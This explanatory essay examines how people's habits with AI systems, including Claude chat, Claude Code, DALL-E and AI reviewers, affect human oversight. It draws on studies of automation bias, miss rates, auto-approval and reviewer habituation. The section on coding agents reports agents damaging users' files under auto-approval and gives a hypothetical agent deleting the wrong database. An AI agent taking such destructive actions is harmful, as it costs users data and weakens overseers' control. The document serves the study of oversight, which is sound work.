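# How people adapt their thinking to AI collaborators, and what this does to human oversight

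## What human oversight asks of people, and how they adapt to machines

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system, with the knowledge and authority to do so. Examples include a radiologist who rereads a scan after software has marked a suspected bleed, and a programmer who reviews code written by an AI agent. An agent is a system that uses tools to carry out several steps, such as editing files or running programs. Hospitals, companies and governments count on overseers to catch mistakes that engineers could not prevent. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

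This safeguard works only if the overseer can judge independently, on grounds other than the AI's own answer. An independent overseer may still be wrong, but not necessarily in the same places as the AI. People who work with AI every day start to phrase requests differently, bundle decisions together and look at results at different moments. Lasting changes of this kind are called adaptations. Some probably improve oversight and others weaken it, and an observer who only counts how often people check will have trouble telling which is which.

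### The overseer's task

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, intervenes, and then monitors again. One example is software that checks head CT scans for bleeding. The radiologist notices that the software has missed a bleed, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override the software, and changes the report. On a longer cycle, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, and a clinical lead can suspend the software for the conditions it handles badly.

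The loop can break at any point. To monitor, the overseer needs the relevant cue to be available, and must detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and an action that is still feasible in the time left. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four similar conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A junior doctor who sees the error but has no right to alter the report lacks causal power, while a consultant who could alter it but doesn't know that the software is wrong lacks epistemic access. Of the four conditions, habit most directly threatens epistemic access, because a person can keep every formal power to intervene and still stop knowing when to use it.

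People can also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts registered disagreement with 44% of the planted errors. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But they rarely revised their own ratings, so a log of changed scores would have shown little of what they had noticed.

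### Which errors slip through

Suppose an AI gets 10 out of 100 items wrong, and a person checking its work misses 30% of those errors, so three go undetected. If the person instead sees the AI's answer before thinking about the item, finds it plausible, and misses 70% of the errors, seven go undetected. The number of undetected errors more than doubles, even though the AI is no less accurate and the person may know just as much.

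The slip-through rate is *e* × *m*, where *e* is the AI's error rate and *m* is the share of the AI's errors that the person misses. The catch rate is 1 − *m*. The person's overall accuracy does not determine *m*, because *m* depends on how much their mistakes overlap with the AI's. Suppose the AI gets 10 items in 100 wrong and a person working alone gets 30 wrong. If the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's, *m* will be about 30%. If they include all ten of the AI's mistakes, *m* is 100% and the check removes no errors. If they include none of them, *m* is zero.

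Reviewers can also spoil correct answers. If *f* is the share of correct outputs that the person changes for the worse, the error rate after review is *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *f*. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct outputs. At that rate, and with an AI that errs on one item in ten, they would catch four or five errors per hundred items and object to nine correct answers. If they had overwritten everything they objected to, the result could have been worse than no review. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore holds that a test must measure both how often people catch AI errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

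Overall accuracy can hide a large change in *m*. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an example from an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Two groups worked through 12 classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, six of which were deliberately misleading. One group recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the other saw the recommendation first. When the advice was misleading, the group that judged first chose the answer favoured by an expert panel 53.5% of the time, against 37.3% for the other group. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

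Half the advice in that experiment was bad, which made the difference easy to see. If the AI erred on only one item in ten, the same percentages would give overall accuracies of 64.0% and 63.3%. A manager looking at those totals would conclude that the order of work hardly matters, even though people who saw the AI's advice first answered wrongly on 63% of the items it got wrong, compared with 47% for the others. The size of the effect may not carry over to a working classroom, because Yan tested this in a single session, with misleading advice that experts had vetted for plausibility, and the two procedures differed in more than their order. But whenever the AI is usually right, overall accuracy will mask a difference in how people handle its errors, because those errors are a small share of the items.

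### Automation bias, complacency and offloading

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

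In the terms used above, *m* was about 80% for the novices and 55% for the veterans. This compares readings with good and bad AI suggestions, not readings with and without AI, so it cannot show how many of those twelve mammograms the radiologists would have misread alone. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that other groups followed bad advice far less often, at a rate of 9.0% among the American public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. That study covered only errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and left out errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

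Convenience, as well as belief, affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material using AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has been reliable so far. Researchers long treated it separately from automation bias, until Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explained both in a single account based on attention. They found that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. This makes it look less like laziness, since watching a machine that seldom fails takes time that the other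 tasks need, and looking away is often reasonable. But someone who has looked away also stops collecting the evidence that would show when to resume monitoring.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the overseer's predicament. It describes how designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits regarded the human operator as unreliable and automated whatever they could. They left the operator to do the tasks they could not automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it failed.

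Bainbridge saw problems with asking operators both to monitor an automated process and to take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is even harder, because skills fade without use and people learn how a process works only by controlling it and seeing the results. An experienced operator may therefore become inexperienced after years of monitoring. Operators also have to take over when something is wrong with the plant and controlling it requires more skill than usual. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

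A further irony applies directly to AI. If designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds a human should accept or reject its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If an AI got 10 of 100 yes-or-no items wrong, and the overseer, judging alone, got 30 wrong, with the errors falling independently, the two would disagree on 34 items and the AI would be right on 27 of them. An overseer who always overrode the AI when they disagreed would raise the number of errors from 10 to 30. One who looked for further evidence at each disagreement might do a great deal of good, but only with the knowledge to recognise that evidence.

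Bainbridge's paper is an argument with few measurements of its own, and parts of it fit chatbots poorly, since reading a draft contract is unlike watching a dial that never moves. The concern it notes about lost skills is more relevant. Automated plants of the day were thought to rely on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Zana Buçinca, who studies the design of human-AI interaction, makes almost the same point in Pillay's *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (2026): companies assume that people have the expertise to tell whether an AI is right, while AI removes the effortful work that builds that expertise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that using AI agents itself erodes the ability to oversee them.

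Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, as people do with notebooks, calculators and maps. It isn't bad in itself. Sam Gilbert, a cognition researcher at University College London, told Pillay that a tool can remove the incentive to use a mental ability without removing the ability itself. Maps gave people less reason to memorise routes, for example, but people can still memorise them. Gilbert doubts that AI will cause widespread loss of skill. His distinction also complicates any claim that it already has, because people who have stopped doing something may still be able to do it.

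### Three readings of a changed habit

A programmer might read every line of an AI agent's code in January but only one line in five by June. At least three things could explain the change, separately or together.

| Reading | What has changed | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention shift | The person checks less where checking pays little and more where it pays more | Checks move towards risky code, and the catch rate for serious errors holds steady or rises |
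| Loss of independence | The person's errors come to coincide with the AI's | Mistakes cluster on items the AI got wrong, while equally hard items it got right stay accurate |
| Loss of skill (deskilling) | The person has become worse at doing or judging the work without AI | Scores fall on tests without AI, even on items the AI handles well, relative to earlier scores and to people who did not use AI |

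The drop from every line to one in five fits all three. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong, either by planting errors or by establishing the truth some other way, and then see which errors the person missed. Switching the AI off also helps to tell them apart.

In the second experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 198 people classified images of fictitious tissue as diseased or healthy according to whether dark or light cells predominated. A simulated AI made suggestions for the first 60 images, and it was wrong every time an image had 60% dark cells and 40% light. Participants then classified 25 more images alone. Depending on which way the AI erred, participants who had received no warning about AI errors misclassified 24% or 35% of the 60/40 images while it made suggestions, and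 24% or 31% after it stopped. On images with 40% dark cells and 60% light, where the AI had been right, unaided error rates were at most 8%.

These participants seem to have picked up the AI's particular mistake rather than lost skill in general, which should have shown up on both kinds of image. They kept making the mistake without the AI, which is a loss of independence. A short warning that AI systems can be biased and mistaken reduced the unaided error rate on the 60/40 images to 13% or 14%. In a third experiment, even assisted participants who had been warned made more errors than a group that never had AI help. The task took about 14 minutes, so the experiments cannot show how long the mistake lasts, or whether people would pick one up in work they know well.

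An attention shift is harder to establish than it may seem, because the person has to know where the AI is weak, and people learn this by catching errors. A programmer who stops reading one kind of file because the agent has never failed there may be right to do so, but if a new version of the agent starts to fail there, the same habit will make the programmer slow to notice.

### What steady use can hide

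Usage figures are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can stay flat while the division of labour between people and AI changes. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, September 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes who carries out a step from who governs the work. Whoever governs the work sets the goal and the criteria, decides what comes next and when to stop, and makes the final judgement. Two people may each consult an AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the central argument. Someone who accepts whatever the AI generates may also consult it ten times, as may someone who cross-checks its output before judging it, or someone who writes a first version alone and asks the AI to criticise it.

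Oversight depends heavily on who sets the criteria for judging an AI's work. Suppose a recruiter uses an AI every day for a year. At first the recruiter writes the job requirements and the AI sorts applications against them. By the end the AI also proposes the requirements, and the recruiter carefully checks its sorting against them. The recruiter still uses the AI for the same number of hours and may even check its work more thoroughly. But those checks now rely on the AI's own requirements, so they will not catch an error in the requirements.

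Conversely, after a serious mistake, a person may use AI just as much but start looking up the sources. There is still little evidence that verification changes separately from use in this way. Ru predicts it, and the nearest support is an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a safety interface raised people's intention to verify but did not significantly change their intention to rely on the AI. The experiment recorded these intentions only once, and they may not match behavior. Ru also warns against inferring people's reasons from logs, because a person may accept an output out of trust, under time pressure, after checking it, or because it matches a view they already held.

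The length of time people have used an AI limits what a study of them can show. In a session lasting minutes, researchers can see people copy an answer or skip a check. Over several weeks, they can see whether people have settled into a strategy. For claims about lost or gained ability, Ru asks for repeated measurement over months or years, including tasks done without AI and tests of error detection. Such long-term data were still lacking when Pillay surveyed the field in May 2026, partly because companies release new systems faster than researchers can study the old ones.

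## How experienced users tell an AI what they want

People tell an AI what they want in a written instruction called a prompt. What they include or leave out affects what they can check later. In *Learning curves*, the March 2026 report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, compared how newer and longer-standing users write prompts. It sampled about a million conversations from one week in February on Claude.ai, its chat service, and counted users as longer-standing if they had signed up at least six months earlier.

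### After six months

Anthropic sorts conversations into five styles. In a directive conversation, the person hands over a whole task in one go, with an instruction such as "write this email", as the marketing news site PPC Land explains. In task iteration, the person works on successive versions with Claude. A feedback loop is a conversation in which the person reports results back, such as an error message, so that Claude can try again. The remaining styles are learning, in which the person wants to understand something, and validation. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) reproduces the figures:

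| Share of conversations | Signed up six months ago or more | Signed up more recently |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 29.4% | 38.1% |
| Task iteration | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Learning | 24.7% | 21.3% |
| Feedback loop | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Validation | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| Scored as successful (any style) | 73.1% | 66.7% |

People who had used the AI longer gave fewer one-shot instructions and went back and forth with it more. At least in chat, this is evidence against Anthropic's suggestion a year earlier that experienced users might automate more of their work.

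The validation row covers people who ask Claude to check their own work, so it does not measure how often people check Claude's. Iteration is closer to oversight, because someone who asks for a second version has usually looked at the first. But iteration can also weaken independent judgment, because a person who starts with a vague idea and refines Claude's draft five times may judge the fifth draft by standards picked up from the first.

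The success figures also need careful interpretation because they are Claude's judgements, not users' reports. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its January report *Economic primitives*, it asked Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, including whether each conversation had succeeded. If a user thanks Claude and leaves, Claude cannot tell from the transcript whether the contract clause it drafted later turned out to be unenforceable. If it believed the clause was sound when drafting it, it may well believe so again when scoring. A higher success rate is therefore compatible with a higher, lower or unchanged catch rate.

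Longer-standing users also use Claude more for their jobs and less for personal matters, so Anthropic tested whether this explained their higher success rate. In a simple regression, their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Comparing people only within the same narrow task, such as financial analysis of a particular company, reduced the gap to about 3 points. Also controlling for the model, type of use and country brought it to about 4.

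These controls do not establish that people learned anything. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start. People who got poor results may also have left, and the data contain no one who signed up a year ago and then gave up. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 75% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 67.5%. If four in five of the less successful half quit within six months, the average among those who remain will be 72.5%, which is 5 points higher even though nobody has improved. Comparing people within the same task would not remove this gap.

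People who signed up six months ago also haven't necessarily had six months of practice. Someone who opened an account a year ago and used it twice counts as a longer-standing user. To find out whether people change, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave. The report presents learning by doing as one possible explanation alongside these others.

### Knowing the subject

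Some of what looks like experience with AI may be knowledge of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

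Claude also rated each person's apparent expertise in the task on five levels, from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Because the rating depends on the task rather than the job title, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. By contrast, Anthropic would count an accountant with no experience of Python as an expert if they could spell out how a script should reconcile the accounts and notice when it got a month-end case wrong.

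Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the person had achieved their aim and there was at least one concrete sign of it, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the person's explicit confirmation. Sessions rated novice met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

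Experts also recovered more often than novices when sessions ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. Verified success in these sessions rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Among novices, 19% of troubled sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for the other levels of expertise. These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the person worked in software.

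Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the finding is somewhat circular: a person may look less expert because their session went badly. Passing tests are also weak evidence against a silent defect, an error that the visible checks miss. Still, the pattern fits the conditions for oversight better than a simple explanation based on clever prompting would. To correct an agent, a person has to recognise that it has gone wrong, and the accountant can do this without reading Python.

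Experts also received much more to check. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, while a novice prompt led to five actions and 600 words. Much of that difference came from the kind of work and user. With those held constant, each step up the five-level scale was associated with about 9% more actions, or roughly 40% more at the highest level than at the lowest. The study doesn't sort people by how long they had used Claude Code, so it cannot show whether the experts had adapted to the agent or would have directed it equally well on their first day.

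### Writing for a better model

An experiment can separate the effects of how people behave from differences between the people themselves. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people recruited online to different image generators without telling them which one they had. Some got DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI model, and others got its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. In the first task, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target picture that stayed on the screen. They had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the top fifth earned a bonus that tripled their pay.

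The prompts from people using DALL-E 3 were 24% longer on average than the other group's, and the difference grew with each attempt. The DALL-E 3 users were also more likely to keep their previous prompt and refine it. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the text in both groups, so the extra words were not padding. Nobody had told the DALL-E 3 users to write this way. They seem to have noticed that the model could make use of more detail and supplied it.

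To find out how much the prompts themselves mattered, the researchers ran DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. Write *Q*(model, prompts) for the average similarity between the generated pictures and the target, and call the models and the prompts written for them old and new. The total gain then splits into two parts:

*Q*(new, new) − *Q*(old, old) = [*Q*(new, old) − *Q*(old, old)] + [*Q*(new, new) − *Q*(new, old)]

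The first bracket, the gain from giving the old prompts to the better model, came to 0.0084 on the similarity scale, or 51% of the total. The second bracket, the gain from prompts written with the better model in hand, came to 0.0079, or 48%. The percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding. The new prompts had no clear benefit when run through the old model, so the additional detail helped only when the model could act on it.

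In the second task, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief, for example for a family brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. Prompts were again about 25% longer with DALL-E 3, but they accounted for only about 7% of the gain, which could be due to chance. An AI judge compared the logos in pairs, so the way it chose between them may have affected the result. The contrast with the first task is still plausible, because a person with a target picture in view can see that the roof is the wrong colour and ask for a different one, while a person designing a logo has many good options and much less to check the result against.

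A third group used DALL-E 3, but another AI model, GPT-4, rewrote their prompts without their knowledge before the image generator received them. The rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of the better model when participants were copying target pictures, apparently because GPT-4 added details or changed the wording in ways that didn't help reproduce them exactly. It made no clear difference for the logos. People who don't know their request was changed may draw the wrong lesson from a poor result.

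Each participant used one model for a single session, with a median time of 24 to 26 minutes including a survey. No one switched from the old model to the new, so "rewriting" means a difference between groups rather than a person revising established habits. People evidently can adjust how they state a request within minutes. It would take a longer study to establish whether they continue to do so for months or keep using prompts that suited a model they no longer use.

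### What friction does to a request

In everyday use, people often discover what they left out of a request when the answer disappoints them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let three outside teams use its data to study this and other questions in spring 2026. The teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations. The Oxford team studied how people felt while using Claude, and METR how much time coding agents saved. The Stanford team examined friction, meaning anything in a conversation that slows a person's progress towards their goal.

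In the Stanford results, reported in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), friction occurred in 49.7% of the conversations. In 42.0% of those cases, a vague request and Claude's misreading of it compounded each other, and in another 18.8%, a vague request alone was the main source. So about three in five cases involved something the person had not specified. Most of the rest came from Claude's own limitations, including invented facts.

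Anthropic concludes that friction often leads people to clarify their intent, refine the output or stay engaged with the problem. When people challenged Claude's reasoning, 81.5% of the friction was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, refinement or learning, compared with 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. People who only reworded their request fared worse, and about a fifth of those cases ended in confusion, delay or no progress.

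A person who corrects an AI's factual error already knows the fact or has looked it up, and that knowledge may explain both the correction and the good outcome. Someone who rewords a request may not know what was wrong with the answer. These results therefore don't show that anyone would do better by challenging the AI more often. The comparison is still useful for oversight because the more successful responses draw on information from outside the AI's answer.

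Claude assigned all of these labels. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a question forcing Claude to name a problem in every conversation will overstate how often things go wrong. The Stanford team reduced that risk by first asking whether there was any friction. But they validated each question on only ten public conversations, revising the wording until Claude's labels matched their own on that same sample, so the 49.7% is best treated as a rough estimate.

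People also put more into their requests when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for tasks with severe or irreversible consequences. Requests for the high-stakes tasks were also about a fifth more specific by the researchers' score, and people used Claude's output unmodified in 13% of those conversations, compared with 21% for trivial tasks. People seem to have paid more attention where it mattered more. At the highest level of stakes, though, they reworked and criticised the output less than they did one level down, and more of them just asked Claude to explain it. Shao and colleagues interpret this in one place as close scrutiny and in another as a possible weakening of oversight where it matters most. Either interpretation could be right, because an explanation from Claude helps someone who then checks it against a statute or a colleague's opinion,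 but may only reassure someone who has nothing to check it against.

The logs cannot show which of these happened. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* does not measure how long each person had used Claude, and it covers single conversations, so it cannot show whether someone who clarified one request later wrote clearer ones. People may also do much of their checking outside the chat. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* lists 24 behaviours that make for safe and effective collaboration with AI, and 13 of them happen there.

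If a person leaves something unspecified and Claude guesses badly, the person notices and has to decide what they want, but a plausible guess causes no friction, so it stands. As models get better at guessing, people who rely on friction will probably discover less often that they never made the decision themselves.

### Criteria fixed before the output is seen

Suppose the treasurer of a small charity wants a script to match bank deposits with a list of donations. A novice might write, "Make me a script that matches our bank statement to our donation list and flags any problems." An experienced user might add that a deposit matches a donation only if the amounts are identical and the dates are no more than three working days apart, that no donation may match two deposits, and that refunds go on a separate list. They might also reconcile March by hand, find seven deposits with no matching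 donation, and check that the script finds the same seven before trusting it.

| Decision | Novice's request | Experienced user's request |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a match | Left to the AI | Same amount, within three working days |
| Whether one donation can match two deposits | Left to the AI | Never |
| What to do with refunds | Left to the AI | List them separately |
| How the script works and how the report looks | Left to the AI | Left to the AI |
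| What would show that the script works | Left open | It finds the same seven unmatched deposits in March |

Both users leave the programming to the AI, as most people in the Claude Code study did, but the experienced user still decides what counts as done.

Now suppose the AI writes a script that compares amounts and ignores dates. It pairs a £50 deposit in March with a £50 donation from the previous June, and reports that every deposit has a match. A conscientious novice may ask how the script decides on a match, learn that it compares amounts, find this reasonable, and confirm in twenty rows that the amounts agree. Despite this effort, the check could not have caught the error, because the novice's standard for a match came from the AI, as did the script. The experienced user runs the script on March's deposits, gets no unmatched deposits instead of the expected seven, and knows without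 reading any code that something is wrong.

The novice's miss rate, *m*, for errors in the matching rule is close to 100%, however many rows they inspect. The experienced user's *m* depends on whether their rules and their March figures are right, and there is no particular reason to expect mistakes in those to match the AI's. The recruiter whose job requirements came from the AI was in the same position as the novice.

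Fixing criteria early also helps because people who see a finished answer first may adjust their idea of what they wanted to fit it. Yan's trainee teachers resisted misleading advice better when they made their own judgment first. They were not setting criteria for a piece of work, but the same reasoning applies. None of the usage studies planted errors in Claude's output to see whether people with fixed criteria caught more of them, so the evidence for this benefit is indirect.

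Writing the criteria first is not enough if the AI supplies them. If a treasurer asks Claude what rules a matching script should follow and pastes the reply into the next prompt, the request will look like an experienced user's, but the check will be only as independent as the treasurer's own review of those rules. This is also a reason to be wary of judging people's oversight by the length or precision of their prompts. A short prompt may be a sign of inattention, or its writer may already have the March figures to check the result against.

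Criteria can be wrong, too. If the card company deducts a fee, a £50 donation will arrive as £48.75, and the rule about identical amounts will reject a correct match. The treasurer should then change the rule, but because of evidence from outside the AI's work, such as the card company's statement, rather than because the script's output looks sensible. It also helps to keep one test out of the prompt. If the treasurer gives the AI the March answers, it may produce a script that handles little besides March, but a February reconciliation it has never seen will still be a fair test.

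None of this requires long experience with AI. The treasurer needs to know about refunds, card fees and last month's accounts, and could have written the better request on the first day of using an AI. Months of use may teach the treasurer which details the AI tends to guess wrong, and so which to spell out. That knowledge is valuable as long as the model stays the same. After an upgrade, the treasurer may spell out rules the new model would follow anyway and leave out the one it now gets wrong.

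## How Claude Code users move from approving steps to approving whole runs

People who use a coding agent have to decide how much it may do before they look at its work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before writing any file or running any shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Users who tired of the questions could tell it to stop asking about a particular kind of command, or turn the questions off altogether.

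Experienced Claude Code users turn off step-by-step approvals more often than new users do, and they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Whether this is better oversight depends on what users caught when they approved each step and why they interrupt the agent now.

### From thirty questions to one

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to move a shop's customer records to a new database and delete the old one. The agent reads the code, edits a dozen files, copies the records, runs some tests and deletes the old database. If it asks permission for each step, the programmer may have to answer thirty questions. With plan approval, the agent first writes out its plan, and the programmer answers one question about the whole plan. With full auto-approve, the programmer answers no questions and judges the run by its result.

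Step-by-step approval and plan approval expose different mistakes. Suppose an agent is supposed to delete an old database, but its last command names the new one. An attentive programmer approving each step would see that command and could stop it. Someone who approved only the plan could not, because the plan correctly said "delete the old database". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about plan approval in general. But if the agent plans to delete the old database before testing the new one, the danger is easy to see in the list of steps, while thirty separate prompts could each show a reasonable command.

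Some approval prompts give the person too little information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In a review of approval designs, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and previews of file edits give people the most information. Most prompts in actual products show a bare command on one line.

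People also hand over decisions in batches when they give instructions. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each instruction set off about ten actions on average. The figure was about eight when the person made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Batching can be compatible with good oversight, and some proposals for improving oversight rely on it, but the person has to look at the batch at a point where the likely mistakes are visible.

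### What the usage logs recorded

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on logs of whole Claude Code sessions and on logs from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. The API logs cover only single tool calls, such as running a piece of code or sending a message.

| Measure | Starting figure | Comparison figure | Where it comes from |
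|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) | Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025 |
| Turns the person interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) | The same group |
| Human interventions per session | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) | Anthropic's own staff using Claude Code |
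| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (highly complex tasks) | Public API |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is stopped by the user. The median turn is about 45 seconds long and has changed little. The longest turns have grown much longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

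Anthropic interprets the first two rows of the table as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are actively monitoring it. Anthropic considers oversight effective when users can intervene when it matters, even if they don't approve every action. If Anthropic is right, this is an attention shift. Experienced users of chat, a different product, also seem to stay involved, since they give fewer one-shot instructions than newcomers.

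### Other explanations for the same figures

The people with 750 sessions are unusual. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, five months after the earliest of these users could have signed up, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. They may have been willing from the beginning to let an agent run, and, as with the longer-standing chat users, less keen people may have quit before getting that far.

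Everyone began with step-by-step approval and had to turn it off, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people who always wanted it but took a while to find the setting. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Longer turns could have a similar effect. Suppose a person stops the agent about once in every 20 minutes that it works, whatever their experience. They will interrupt about 5% of turns that last one minute and about 9% of turns that last just under two minutes, even though they are no more watchful during the longer turns. Anthropic reports interruptions per turn, not per minute of work, so the published rates cannot rule this out.

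Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from people who already had enough help to continue alone, 7% from people who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from people who had changed their minds about the requirements. People who interrupt because they changed the requirements may improve the result, but they have not caught an error.

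If these proportions are the same for new and experienced users, interruptions that add context or a correction rise with experience from a very low level, about 1.6 in every 100 turns, to about 2.9. The technology news site The Decoder was less enthusiastic about the figures than Anthropic. Its article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* observed that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

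The other two rows of the table do little to support Anthropic's reading. The company's staff intervened less over time, and Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months. A better agent would produce both changes. But because Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, staff who paid less attention would produce them too if some failures went unnoticed.

The API figures compare tasks rather than users' experience, because Anthropic cannot see how long anyone has used another company's product. They suggest that people are less involved in complex work, such as writing a compiler, than in simple work, such as editing a line of code. Anthropic offers two reasons: approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both percentages are upper bounds on human involvement, because Claude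 sometimes detected it where there was none. Complex tasks are also not necessarily risky, so lower involvement in them does not prove that people neglect dangerous tasks.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

The logs aren't enough to tell whether experienced users catch a larger share of Claude's mistakes, because they don't record the mistakes users missed. New users make an estimated 16 corrective interruptions per 1,000 turns, and experienced users make 29. If each interruption stops one mistake and Claude makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 turns for both groups, new users catch 32% of them and experienced users catch 58%. But if experienced users set harder tasks and Claude makes 120 mistakes per 1,000 turns for them, they catch only 24%.

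*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Auto-approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative approval prompts to 31. In some cases, people found out about a mistake only after the damage, when interrupting the agent could no longer help. The reports can't show how dangerous auto-approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident.

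The logs can also understate oversight. A programmer may let the agent run for half an hour without interrupting it, then read every changed line in another program or send the work to a colleague for review. Interruptions are only one part of supervision. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers start supervising when they configure the agent and plan the task, and continue through verification.

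Checking at the end can still miss errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who searched the record of an agent's actions for errors missed small ones with large consequences. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

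### The same reviewers over seven months

Following the same people over time removes much of the self-selection problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change that someone must approve before it enters the project. Each person had reviewed at least ten from agents, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews in about seven months of 2025.

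The researchers split each reviewer's record at its midpoint. From the first half to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers approved more often, and 28% approved less often. Over roughly the same period, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

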